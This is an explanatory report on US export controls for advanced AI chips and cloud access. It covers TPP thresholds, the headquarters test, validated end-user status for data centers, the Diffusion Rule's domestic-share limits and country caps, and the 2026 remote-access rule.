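# Conditions on AI chip exports and cloud access: validated end users, domestic-build requirements and remote-access rules

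## How US export controls reach AI chips and data centers

The United States restricts the sale abroad of the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the EAR have covered advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, at first for sales to China and from 2023 for sales to some forty countries. BIS (2023) justified the controls on military grounds in its October 2023 rule, arguing that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

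Permission to buy often comes with conditions. A foreign buyer may have to guard its chips to a set standard, check who its own customers are, or accept limits on where it installs them. Some schemes also made access conditional on computing power or investment inside the United States. Not all of these conditions are law. The most ambitious scheme, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025, usually called the Diffusion Rule, extended the need for official permission to every country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but removed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote-access rule. For the eighteen months in between, the printed regulations differed from the rules that BIS applied.

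### Which chips the rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) classify products by number, with advanced chips under 3A090 and computers built around them under 4A090. Entries ending in ".z" cover products that the EAR classify under other numbers, such as servers with encryption functions, when they contain a 3A090 chip.

What puts a chip in 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance, or TPP:

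TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because each of these operations is a multiplication followed by an addition. Data sheets usually count the pair as two operations already, so a calculation from data-sheet figures drops the 2 and multiplies trillions of operations per second by bit length. It uses the figure for dense calculation, not the higher advertised one that assumes the chip can skip zeros.

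Nvidia's H100, a data center chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip runs twice as fast. The newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, reaches about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 36,000. The 2023 rule set the threshold for the strictest class, 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's. A weaker chip can still fall under 3A090 because of its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that BIS adopted this measure in 2023 in place of interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with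 other chips.

Export controls measure servers and whole data centers by aggregate total processing performance (TPP). License applicants add up the TPP of every chip in an item, according to the text of the Export Administration Regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 126,600. The remote-access rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 for computing power supplied to certain customers. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives a similar figure, just under 760. About 333 B200s would also reach the threshold.

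### One server, step by step

Suppose a company in California designs an AI chip. A foundry in Taiwan fabricates it, another Taiwanese firm packages it, and a third builds it into a server. A dealer sells the server to a data center in Malaysia, whose operator rents time on it to a company in Shenzhen. At every step, a lawyer would ask whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within US jurisdiction, and then whether this particular movement needs permission. An item may remain subject to the EAR for its whole life and still need no permission for most movements.

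The designer first sends its design files to Taiwan. This is an export, meaning the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, because the EAR treat software and technology, as well as hardware, as items.

US export controls can apply to a chip made in Taiwan that has never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if its maker used certain US technology or software, or equipment that is itself a product of such technology. This covers nearly all advanced chips. A May 2025 summary on Mondaq describes how BIS applied the rule to Huawei's Ascend chips, which are designed in China. BIS considered it likely that the chips' developers or manufacturers had used covered US technology, software or equipment, so someone had probably needed a license to send the design files to the factory and another to send the chips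 back. Anyone who then used the chips, knowing of a violation, risked committing one themselves.

BIS has widened this reach several times. In 2023 it extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips from China and Macau to the wider group of countries subject to license requirements. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) made further changes, and the Diffusion Rule made the reach worldwide. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it dropped most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

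Foundries and packaging companies also have duties. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in class 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer or the packager, or if the designer qualifies as "authorized" by meeting set criteria. In April 2026 BIS (2026) postponed a cutoff date in these rules, and in November it narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered in Israel, for example, can no longer qualify as "authorized" and face disruption unless they already have BIS's approval.

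When the finished server leaves Taiwan for Malaysia, the shipment is a reexport, meaning that an item subject to the EAR is moving from one foreign country to another. The rule binds the dealer even if it has no American office. Once the server is in Malaysia, a change of user or use within the country is an in-country transfer, which can also require permission. The data center operator therefore has obligations long after delivery, even if it took no part in the original sale.

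A customer in Shenzhen can send work to a machine in Malaysia and get results back without receiving a chip, a program or a design file. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity in this way is a service outside the EAR. The remote-access rule restricts the arrangement by controlling the hardware. A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will supply more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from China and certain other countries. An operator that later starts supplying that much to such companies also needs one.

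### Licenses, exceptions and "knowledge"

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise forbid. BIS publishes its policy for reviewing applications. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. Licenses can also carry conditions; according to the Mondaq summary, those for the Middle East usually prohibit companies headquartered in China from using the chips, whether in person or over a network. BIS was thus regulating some remote use through license conditions well before it wrote a general rule on remote access.

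A license exception is a standing permission in the EAR to export without applying for a license. It is open to anyone who meets its terms, which may include notifying BIS beforehand or keeping records. Under validated end-user status, BIS vets a buyer once and then lets it receive shipments without a license for each. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened this status to data centers.

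Most license requirements depend on what the item is and where it is going, but end-use controls depend on what someone will do with it. They can apply in a country where a chip otherwise needs no license, and they can override other permissions. When BIS named companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that may receive advanced AI chips without a license, it warned that their approval does not lift the end-use and end-user controls.

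These controls generally depend on whether the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that in the EAR the word includes awareness of a high probability, and other lawyers explain it as "knowledge or reason to know". A dealer that receives an order for a thousand chips from a data center whose only visible customer is Chinese therefore cannot protect itself by not asking how the chips will be used.

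### Country groups and the headquarters test

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) place countries in lettered groups, and a country can be in more than one. Three groups matter most for chips: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo). From November 2023, exporting an advanced AI chip to any country in those groups required a license, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6, which cover allies and partners. A 2023 Mondaq article put the number of affected countries at 43, including most of the Middle East.

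The controls center on Group D:5, which has 22 members according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among them, but also Haiti, Lebanon and Nicaragua. The restricted countries are those in D:5 plus Macau.

Moving a country between groups can change dozens of permissions at once, and BIS does not always want all of those changes. In July 2026, it moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which would normally have removed the license requirement for chip sales to every buyer there. However, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, keeps the requirement for all buyers except the UAE government and companies that BIS has listed by name.

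Controls based on destination alone would be easy to get around, since a Chinese company can open an office anywhere. The rules therefore also apply a headquarters test, which assigns a company to the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a Beijing technology company might set up a subsidiary in Singapore to run a data center. Before November 2026, Singapore was in none of the license groups, and a locally owned firm there could buy H100s without a license. But a seller needed a license to ship them to the subsidiary, just as it would for a shipment to Shanghai, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. Placing a holding company in a third country between the two would not remove the requirement, because the test depends on the ultimate parent.

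BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies subject to license requirements for reasons specific to each company. The Affiliates Rule extended controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but BIS (2025) suspended it for a year, until November 9, 2026, unless it extends the suspension. The headquarters test does not depend on that rule and applies to advanced AI chips whether or not any company in the corporate chain is on a list.

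### What BIS enforced from May 2025 to November 2026

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. The older controls stayed in force, so sellers still needed licenses for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (except those also in A:5 or A:6) and for companies headquartered in the restricted countries, wherever they operated.

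On the same day, BIS issued a policy statement on AI training. A seller could violate the end-use controls by supplying chips to a data center anywhere if it knew that the customer would train a model for a company headquartered in a restricted country, and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This was much narrower than a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, because it didn't cover training ordinary commercial models, though a seller had reason to examine such deals more closely.

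BIS introduced the headquarters test on November 17, 2023, as an end-user control in one part of the EAR. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved the test to another part for the strongest class of chips and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could wonder whether the headquarters test still applied. More than a year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test had applied all along because it predated the Diffusion Rule.

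Press accounts treated the BIS guidance as the closing of a loophole. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* suggested that the best American chips might have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, and called the number unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reported a claim that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. However, the Mondaq summary, written just after the May 2025 announcement, had already listed companies with Chinese headquarters or parents among the buyers that still needed licenses anywhere in the world, so a careful exporter had fair warning. But BIS acknowledged that it had been receiving questions, and said bona fide data center operators need not stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance "until further notice", which suggests it believed some such chips were already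 in place.

On November 19, 2026, the remote-access rule replaced the worldwide license requirement with one for the older country groups plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-headquartered buyers in those five countries are exempt if the seller files reports. Law firms still described the rule as current on December 3. It is an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027, and may change. BIS writes "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout the rule, following an executive order.

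| Date | What it does | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS sets the first controls on advanced AI chips for China | In force, much amended |
| November 17, 2023 | BIS simplifies the chip thresholds, adds countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, and introduces the headquarters test | In force, as amended |
| October 2, 2024 | BIS opens validated end-user status to data centers | Removed November 19, 2026 |
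| December 5, 2024 | BIS adds to the foreign direct product rules | In force, as amended |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing and country caps | Not enforced from May 2025; rescinded November 19, 2026, apart from a few provisions |
| January 16, 2025 | BIS makes foundries and packagers presume that advanced logic chips are controlled | In force; tightened November 2026 |
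| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Overtaken by the formal rescission |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for one year | Suspension set to end November 9, 2026, absent an extension |
| January 15, 2026 | BIS moves certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review | In force |
| March 2026 | Draft Commerce Department rule on AI chip exports | Withdrawn; never in force |
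| May 31, 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies | Headquarters test in force |
| July 10, 2026 | Federal Register notice moves the UAE to A:5 and lists approved recipients of chips | In force |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS controls remote access, adds five license countries and rescinds the Diffusion Rule | In force as an interim final rule; data centers already serving restricted-country companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license |

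## Validated end-user status for data centers

A company that builds a large data center buys its chips in many shipments over several years. Where advanced AI chips need a license, each order can require another application to BIS. Validated end-user (VEU) status let a buyer go through one thorough vetting instead, after which its American suppliers could ship under a general authorization (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In exchange, for as long as it held the status, the buyer had to guard the chips to an agreed standard, tell BIS twice a year who was using them, and let American officials inspect the site.

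Validated end-user status for data centers lasted from October 2024 to November 2026. No data center can apply for it today, although BIS's list of approved recipients in the UAE now serves a similar purpose there.

### The older program

The validated end-user (VEU) program dates from June 2007, according to BIS (2025), and until October 2024 it applied only in China and India. The list of holders BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) that month has eleven names, ten in China and one in India. Most are semiconductor companies.

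The items a holder could receive varied widely. Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin could import machine tools, but only if they were no more accurate than 13 microns. Samsung's memory-chip factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi could receive almost anything covered by the EAR that they needed for production, except equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits.

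In October 2024 BIS renamed this arrangement General VEU and built the data center version on the same framework, with stricter terms. A General VEU could use its goods in any facility it effectively controlled, while a data center VEU could use its goods only in its own facility. The data center VEU could move them within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad.

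### What an applicant disclosed

Data centers could seek the status in any country where advanced AI chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. Besides chips, the authorization could cover any other controlled item that a data center needed and that required a license for that country, except military goods and items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons.

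For example, a Saudi cloud company that wanted to build a large data center near Riyadh could apply for the status itself, or a supplier could apply on its behalf. The application had to describe the company's structure, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, any ties to governments or armed forces, and any dealings with companies on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. It also had to list the items the company wanted, with technical specifications, and explain why the data center needed each one.

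The company then had to name its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it or another exceptional circumstance applied. A cloud company buys chips for its customers to use, so BIS wanted to know who those customers would be before the first shipment.

Security took up much of the rest. For each site the company had to describe its physical protection, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and its rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines. It also had to submit an information security plan with six parts:

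- a cybersecurity plan;
- a plan for logging and monitoring activity;
- a technology control plan, stating how much computing power each use would need;
- for cloud providers, the standard configuration of the service and the way it identifies customers and controls their access;
- a personnel security plan;
- a plan for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents.

Officials could check an applicant's chip order against its technology control plan. If the applicant said it would run a customer-service chatbot but asked for enough chips to train a large model, officials could ask why it needed the extra chips.

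BIS also required a plan for managing suppliers. Its introduction to the rule described the aim as keeping out "prohibited" technology and vendors, but the binding text specified that the plan must keep equipment of Chinese origin out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. An operator that already used Chinese networking equipment might have had to replace working hardware before receiving any chips.

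### Who decided, and on what terms

Applications went to the End-User Review Committee, which is made up of representatives from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies where appropriate. The committee considered the applicant's record of compliance with export controls, its ability to prevent misuse or diversion of computing power, its relationships with other companies, and its willingness to accept inspections. It could also ask for an inspection before approval.

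Approval depended partly on factors the company could not control. The committee considered whether the host government had assured the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely, and BIS told interested companies that their governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The committee also weighed the country's own export controls and its support for the international agreements that coordinate such controls. The Saudi company could therefore have had to wait for two governments to negotiate, even if its application was flawless.

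If the committee approved, BIS sent the company a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions attached. BIS planned to tailor the conditions to the risk in each case. Its examples included denying access to anyone who worked for an entity or country of concern, and requiring the company to promise not to supply such customers with computing power above a set threshold. The October 2024 rule did not specify that threshold.

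A refusal carried no formal penalty. It created no new license requirement, and the company could still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

### After approval

Before its first shipment, a supplier had to get a signed certification from the data center about how the data center would use the items and comply with the program. The supplier also had to notify the data center in writing of what it was sending under the authorization, on a schedule the two had agreed on.

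The data center reported to BIS by July 15 on the first half of the year and by January 15 on the second. Each report had to include an inventory of items received, the dates they arrived and who received them, how the data center was using its computing power, and what each customer was using. Companies that shipped from one foreign country to another under the authorization, such as a server dealer in Taiwan, filed their own half-yearly reports on quantities and values. BIS could compare the dealer's deliveries with the data center's inventory, and American officials could inspect records at the site.

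The statements in the application also remained binding. The data center had to report any material change promptly, even while its application was pending. A change of ownership would presumably have been a material change, since the committee had vetted the previous owner.

Section 748.15 of the EAR governed the program and allowed BIS to revise, suspend or revoke a company's authorization, entirely or in part. The section listed no grounds for doing so and gave no notice period.

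### Universal and National VEUs

In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement gave many more companies a reason to want VEU status. BIS also used the rule to split data center VEU status into two types. Universal VEUs could build in most of the world under a single approval, while National VEUs could build only in named places, up to a cap on computing power.

Eligibility depended on where a company was headquartered, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Only companies headquartered in the United States or one of a short list of close allies could seek Universal status. Companies from anywhere else could seek National status, with some limitations, unless they or their ultimate parents were headquartered in the restricted countries. A well-secured Indian or Saudi company could therefore become a National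 VEU but not a Universal one.

BIS had strategic as well as security reasons for favoring American companies. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS argued that American developers might need large clusters of chips abroad to keep their lead in AI, and might need to store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. BIS also acknowledged that some risk of theft or diversion remained, even with a validated company in an allied country with strong export controls.

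The Diffusion Rule also made the status more valuable than it had been in 2024. It capped the total computing power that could go to each of most countries, but chips shipped to either kind of VEU did not count toward the cap. A company without the status had to compete with every other licensed buyer for its country's share. The new VEUs had their own volume limits, and Universal VEUs had to keep a minimum share of their computing power in certain places.

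BIS's guidance also specified that the owner of the chips should be the applicant. Other companies may own the building, guard it or run the software. If the chip owner could not vouch for everything itself, it had to identify the other companies involved, and BIS could require written assurances from them.

The security terms were in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR. BIS's public summary listed:

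- security of ownership;
- compliance with FedRAMP High for chips and data;
- cybersecurity measures specific to AI;
- supply-chain security;
- personnel security.

The list ended with "etc.", so it was not complete. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving the cloud services that federal agencies use, and High is its strictest level, for the most sensitive unclassified data. It covers physical access to buildings, staff screening and network protection. In October 2024 BIS had mostly asked applicants to describe their own arrangements, with a general reference to US government standards. FedRAMP High gave officials a fixed standard for judging applicants. It also made qualifying harder, because an operator with good security of a different design would still have had to meet the American requirements.

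Companies had until January 15, 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10, eight months longer than BIS allowed for the rest of the Diffusion Rule. The legal publisher JD Supra described those paragraphs as the baseline security obligations for VEUs. The authorizations were available immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them. In principle, a company could have held VEU status for months before it had to meet the baseline obligations.

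They never did in practice, because by then BIS had announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### Did any data center receive the status?

It is unclear whether BIS ever granted data center VEU status. BIS expected about ten applications under the October 2024 rule. Any successful applicant would have been named in supplement no. 7 to part 748, the public list of holders. The edition printed with that rule listed only General VEUs, as expected on the program's first day.

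Applicants had little time to qualify. The original terms lasted just over three months before BIS replaced them, and the Universal and National versions had four months before BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Under the original terms, an applicant also needed its government to give assurances to the United States.

The May 2025 announcement left it unclear whether companies could still obtain data center VEU status. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, listed the update to the data center VEU among the Diffusion Rule's changes, so it was part of what BIS had promised to rescind. An agency can suspend a prohibition by not enforcing it, but VEU status is useful only if officials process applications and issue letters. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. A cautious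 operator would probably have gone back to ordinary licenses.

The remote-access rule ended the uncertainty on November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight lists the data center VEU among the authorizations that BIS removed. The removal looks deliberate, because the status was older than the Diffusion Rule and BIS could have undone that rule by returning to the October 2024 terms. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also kept a license exception from January 2025 for the manufacture of advanced computing items.

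### How secure was the status?

The memory-chip factories in China are the best evidence of how secure a holder's status was. Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel's unit in Dalian had been on the validated end-user list since 2013. On August 29, 2025, BIS adopted an order removing all three, effective December 31, which gave them four months' notice, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology regulation.

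BIS also removed entries from the VEU list as part of a set of rules it published in December 2024.

From December 31, 2025, the factories no longer had VEU status, and their suppliers needed ordinary BIS licenses for controlled tools and parts that they had previously shipped under the standing authorization. BIS could still grant these licenses, but it can limit them by quantity, purpose and duration, so the factories could no longer plan on a steady supply as they had before.

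Digital Policy Alert describes the order as closing the program to foreign-owned chip factories in China. That wording suggests a change of policy toward these factories as a group, more than a punishment for one factory's conduct. If so, a holder could comply with every condition and still lose its status.

The comparison with data centers has limits, because the factories were in China, where American policy was tightening and data centers could not obtain VEU status at all. A chip factory also needs a constant flow of parts and materials, whereas a finished data center can keep running on the chips it has. Without VEU status, it would have trouble replacing failed hardware, adding a second building or moving to a new generation of chips. But the same committee administered both kinds of status, and the same one-sentence power of revocation applied to both. An investor deciding whether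 to finance a data center over ten years had no legal assurance that the data center would keep its VEU status that long.

### Was pre-vetting a good idea?

BIS made two main claims for the program. The first, as summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was that it would ensure high standards of physical security and cybersecurity at data centers with advanced AI systems. The second was that it would spare exporters a series of individual licenses.

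A company that planned to buy chips repeatedly would have needed fewer licenses with validated end-user status. A company making one large purchase had less to gain, since it would have exchanged a single license application for a longer review and years of reporting. It is hard to judge how quick the review would have been, because there is no established case of a data center completing it. The need for assurances from the host government suggests that some applicants would have waited a long time.

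The security argument is stronger, though BIS can also attach security conditions to ordinary licenses. The VEU program added oversight of the whole site over time. A license application concerns a particular transaction, but a data center can change its customers many times after the chips arrive. Half-yearly reports on customers and usage would have shown BIS some of those changes. A holder that wanted more chips also had a continuing reason to comply with the program's conditions, although that incentive would have weakened once it had finished buying, or if it came to believe that BIS might revoke its status even if it complied.

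Cost was a serious objection. BIS relied on an existing estimate of 29.4 minutes of paperwork per submission, which is not believable for an application that includes a security plan, a supply-chain plan and a list of customers. Meeting the standards would have cost far more than the paperwork. Much of that cost was fixed, so it would have weighed more on a company with one data center than on a company with fifty.

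This gave large American cloud companies an advantage even before the headquarters rules applied. They already sold FedRAMP High services to the US government and employed staff who knew the standard, while a regional competitor might have had to start without either. Smaller companies could still apply for ordinary licenses, but under the Diffusion Rule they would have had to compete for chips within a national cap.

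The committee's discretion made matters worse for newcomers because BIS set out each holder's conditions in a letter to the company. The public list gave only names, sites and permitted items, so a new applicant could not easily learn what terms an earlier one had accepted. The conditions were flexible because a site that rents computing power to hundreds of foreign customers poses different risks from one that serves a single hospital network. Published minimum terms, with extra conditions for riskier sites, would have kept most of that flexibility and let applicants know the basic requirements in advance. Supplement no. 10 was a step in that direction, but BIS abandoned it before its baseline security obligations took effect.

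## Domestic shares and country caps

A company with Universal VEU status under the Diffusion Rule could build data centers in most of the world, but it had to keep most of its computing power in the United States and a group of allied countries. Other buyers faced quantity caps, some set per country and some per company. These rules set numerical limits on how much AI computing power companies could build outside the United States and its closest allies, which earlier export controls had not done. BIS never enforced the limits and has since rescinded them.

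### The three percentages

BIS set ceilings for Universal VEUs in paragraph 6 of supplement no. 10 to part 748. A Universal VEU could have no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. One headquartered in the United States could also have no more than 50% outside the United States.

The allied group was the United States plus Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

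Most people know the limits as floors of 75% in the allied group and 50% at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) used these floors and expressed them in chips. In the binding text, the limits apply to total processing performance (TPP), which can change whether a company complies. For example, an American company with 600,000 H100s at home and 400,000 B200s abroad has 60% of its chips at home. But a B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so only about 40% of the company's computing power is at home, which is below the 50% floor.

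### What counted, and when

The calculation for the 50% limit was:

share abroad = TPP of owned chips outside the United States ÷ TPP of all owned chips

The other two limits use the same denominator, but the numerator covers chips outside the allied group for one limit and chips in a single country outside it for the other. The numerator and denominator include only chips that meet the 3A090.a threshold and belong to the company, its subsidiaries or its parents. The threshold is based on performance, so a processor that a cloud company designed for its own use would count in the same way as one from Nvidia.

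Chips in the United States also counted toward a company's total, even though installing them required no export license. A new data center in Ohio therefore increased how much its owner could install in India.

Rented chips count toward their owner's total. If an AI developer rents 500,000 chips in Texas from a cloud company and owns only 100,000, all in Ireland, then all of its counted computing power is abroad. As a Universal VEU, it would have broken the 50% limit. An American cloud company could have kept chips in India out of its own total by renting them from a local owner instead of installing its own. BIS partly closed this route by requiring both the owner and the operator of the chips to hold VEU status.

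BIS said it would measure the 50% limit on February 1 and August 1, when each VEU had to account for its chips facility by facility. Half-yearly reports were due separately, in January and July. Since companies did not have to comply with the rule until May 15, 2025, the first measurement would have fallen on August 1 of that year. A company could apparently exceed the limit between measurement dates if it was back under by the next one.

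The 25% and 7% limits had no such clause. BIS forbade companies to "transfer or install" more than those shares so, read literally, the limits applied on the day of each shipment. No enforcement case tested that reading.

Retiring chips at home could also push a company over the limit. A company with 500,000 H100s in the United States and 500,000 abroad is at the 50% limit. If it scraps 100,000 old chips in the United States, its share abroad rises to about 56% without any new exports. The half-yearly accounts had to include chips lost to damage, failure or resale, so BIS would have seen the change. Paragraph 6 did not specify a deadline for correcting it.

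### A company with a million H100s

An American company might have chips with the combined computing power of 1,000,000 H100s, a TPP of about 15.8 billion. As a Universal VEU, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country there. Three countries could have held only 210,000 in total, so the company would have needed at least four to use its full allowance. It could have put the remaining 250,000 in allied countries such as Japan or Ireland.

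BIS applied the 50% limit only to companies headquartered in the United States, so a French company of the same size could have kept all its AI chips in France.

The limits also determine how many chips a company must add in one place to add one in another. The 50% limit allows no more than half of a company's chips to be abroad, so a company at the limit must add one chip at home for each one it adds abroad.

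Under the 7% limit, a company can have at most 7% of its chips in any one country outside the allied group. For every 7 chips there, it must have at least 93 elsewhere, or about 13.3 times as many.

| Limit | Companies covered | Maximum for a fleet of 1,000,000 H100s | Needed for each extra chip at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% outside the United States | Universal VEUs headquartered in the United States | 500,000 | 1 in the United States |
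| 25% outside the allied group | All Universal VEUs | 250,000 | 3 in the allied group |
| 7% in one country outside the group | All Universal VEUs | 70,000 | About 13.3 anywhere else |

"Anywhere else" includes other countries outside the allied group, subject to the other limits. An American company that wanted 100,000 H100s in India would have needed about 1.43 million in total, at least 714,000 of them in the United States.

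These ratios constrain a company only once it reaches the limit. A company with 800,000 of its one million chips in the United States could have added 600,000 in allied countries before it had to add any more at home.

The White House announced that Universal VEUs could place up to 7% of their capacity "in countries around the world", likely "hundreds of thousands of chips". That number is hard to reconcile with a 7% limit for a single country, since a company would need about 2.9 million H100s for its 7% to reach 200,000. Across several countries, the 25% limit would allow a company with 800,000 H100s to place 200,000.

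A company could also avoid the percentages by not seeking Universal VEU status. A license exception for the allied group let American and other allied companies receive chips anywhere in the group without a license, and it set no minimum share for the United States. Once a buyer's total reached a TPP of 253 million, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send BIS a certificate in which the buyer promised, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group. An American company that built only in Canada and Germany could therefore have put 80% of its chips there. If it took Universal VEU status to also build in Brazil, its Canadian and German data centers would count toward the 50% limit.

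### Country allocations

Buyers without VEU status needed ordinary licenses for large orders if they were in a country that was neither in the allied group nor restricted. BIS gave each of these countries an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, equivalent to 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 B200s. BIS would presume in favor of approving applications until a country reached its allocation, after which its policy was to deny them.

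Every country got the same allocation, so India, with about 1.4 billion people, got as much as Malta, with about half a million. BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100% for a country whose government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. The White House said these governments would also align their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. BIS created a list of qualifying countries, but it named none when it published the list.

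BIS also tried to stop sellers from reserving a country's allocation for customers they did not yet have. An application had to include a purchase order for the actual quantity, although the order could depend on BIS granting the license. Licenses would generally last one year instead of the usual four.

The allocation capped the total installed over the whole period. A country that used all of it in 2025 would get no more chips in 2026, except replacements for those it had lost or resold. BIS set no figure for years after 2027. It promised to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

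### National VEU caps

Companies with National VEU status had separate allocations of their own. The cap applied to each company in each country, so a company approved in both India and Brazil would have had two separate caps. It rose over time:

| Period | Cap in TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 26,000 |
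| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 35,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 53,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 75,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 97,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 141,000 |

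The figures in H100s are almost exactly round, which suggests that BIS started with a number of H100s and multiplied. Like the country allocations, they are cumulative totals, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter.

BIS said it had estimated how large a cluster of chips companies would need to train the most advanced models, and how fast that size would grow. It then set the caps about twelve months, or one generation, behind. A National VEU could therefore build a cluster as large as the leading developers had needed a year earlier. The one-year gap depended on a three-year forecast for a fast-moving industry. It would widen if the leading clusters grew faster than BIS expected. If they grew more slowly, the caps might not stop anyone from matching the leading developers.

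### Small orders

BIS exempted small purchases from licensing. Each buyer outside the restricted countries could receive chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year (about 1,700 H100s or 750 B200s), and these did not count against the country's allocation. The headquarters test also applied to these purchases.

The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and first get a signed statement that the buyer was still within its annual limit. It had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. For any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the seller had to notify BIS beforehand. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a business could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. Someone who set up several companies with no visible connection would have been harder to catch.

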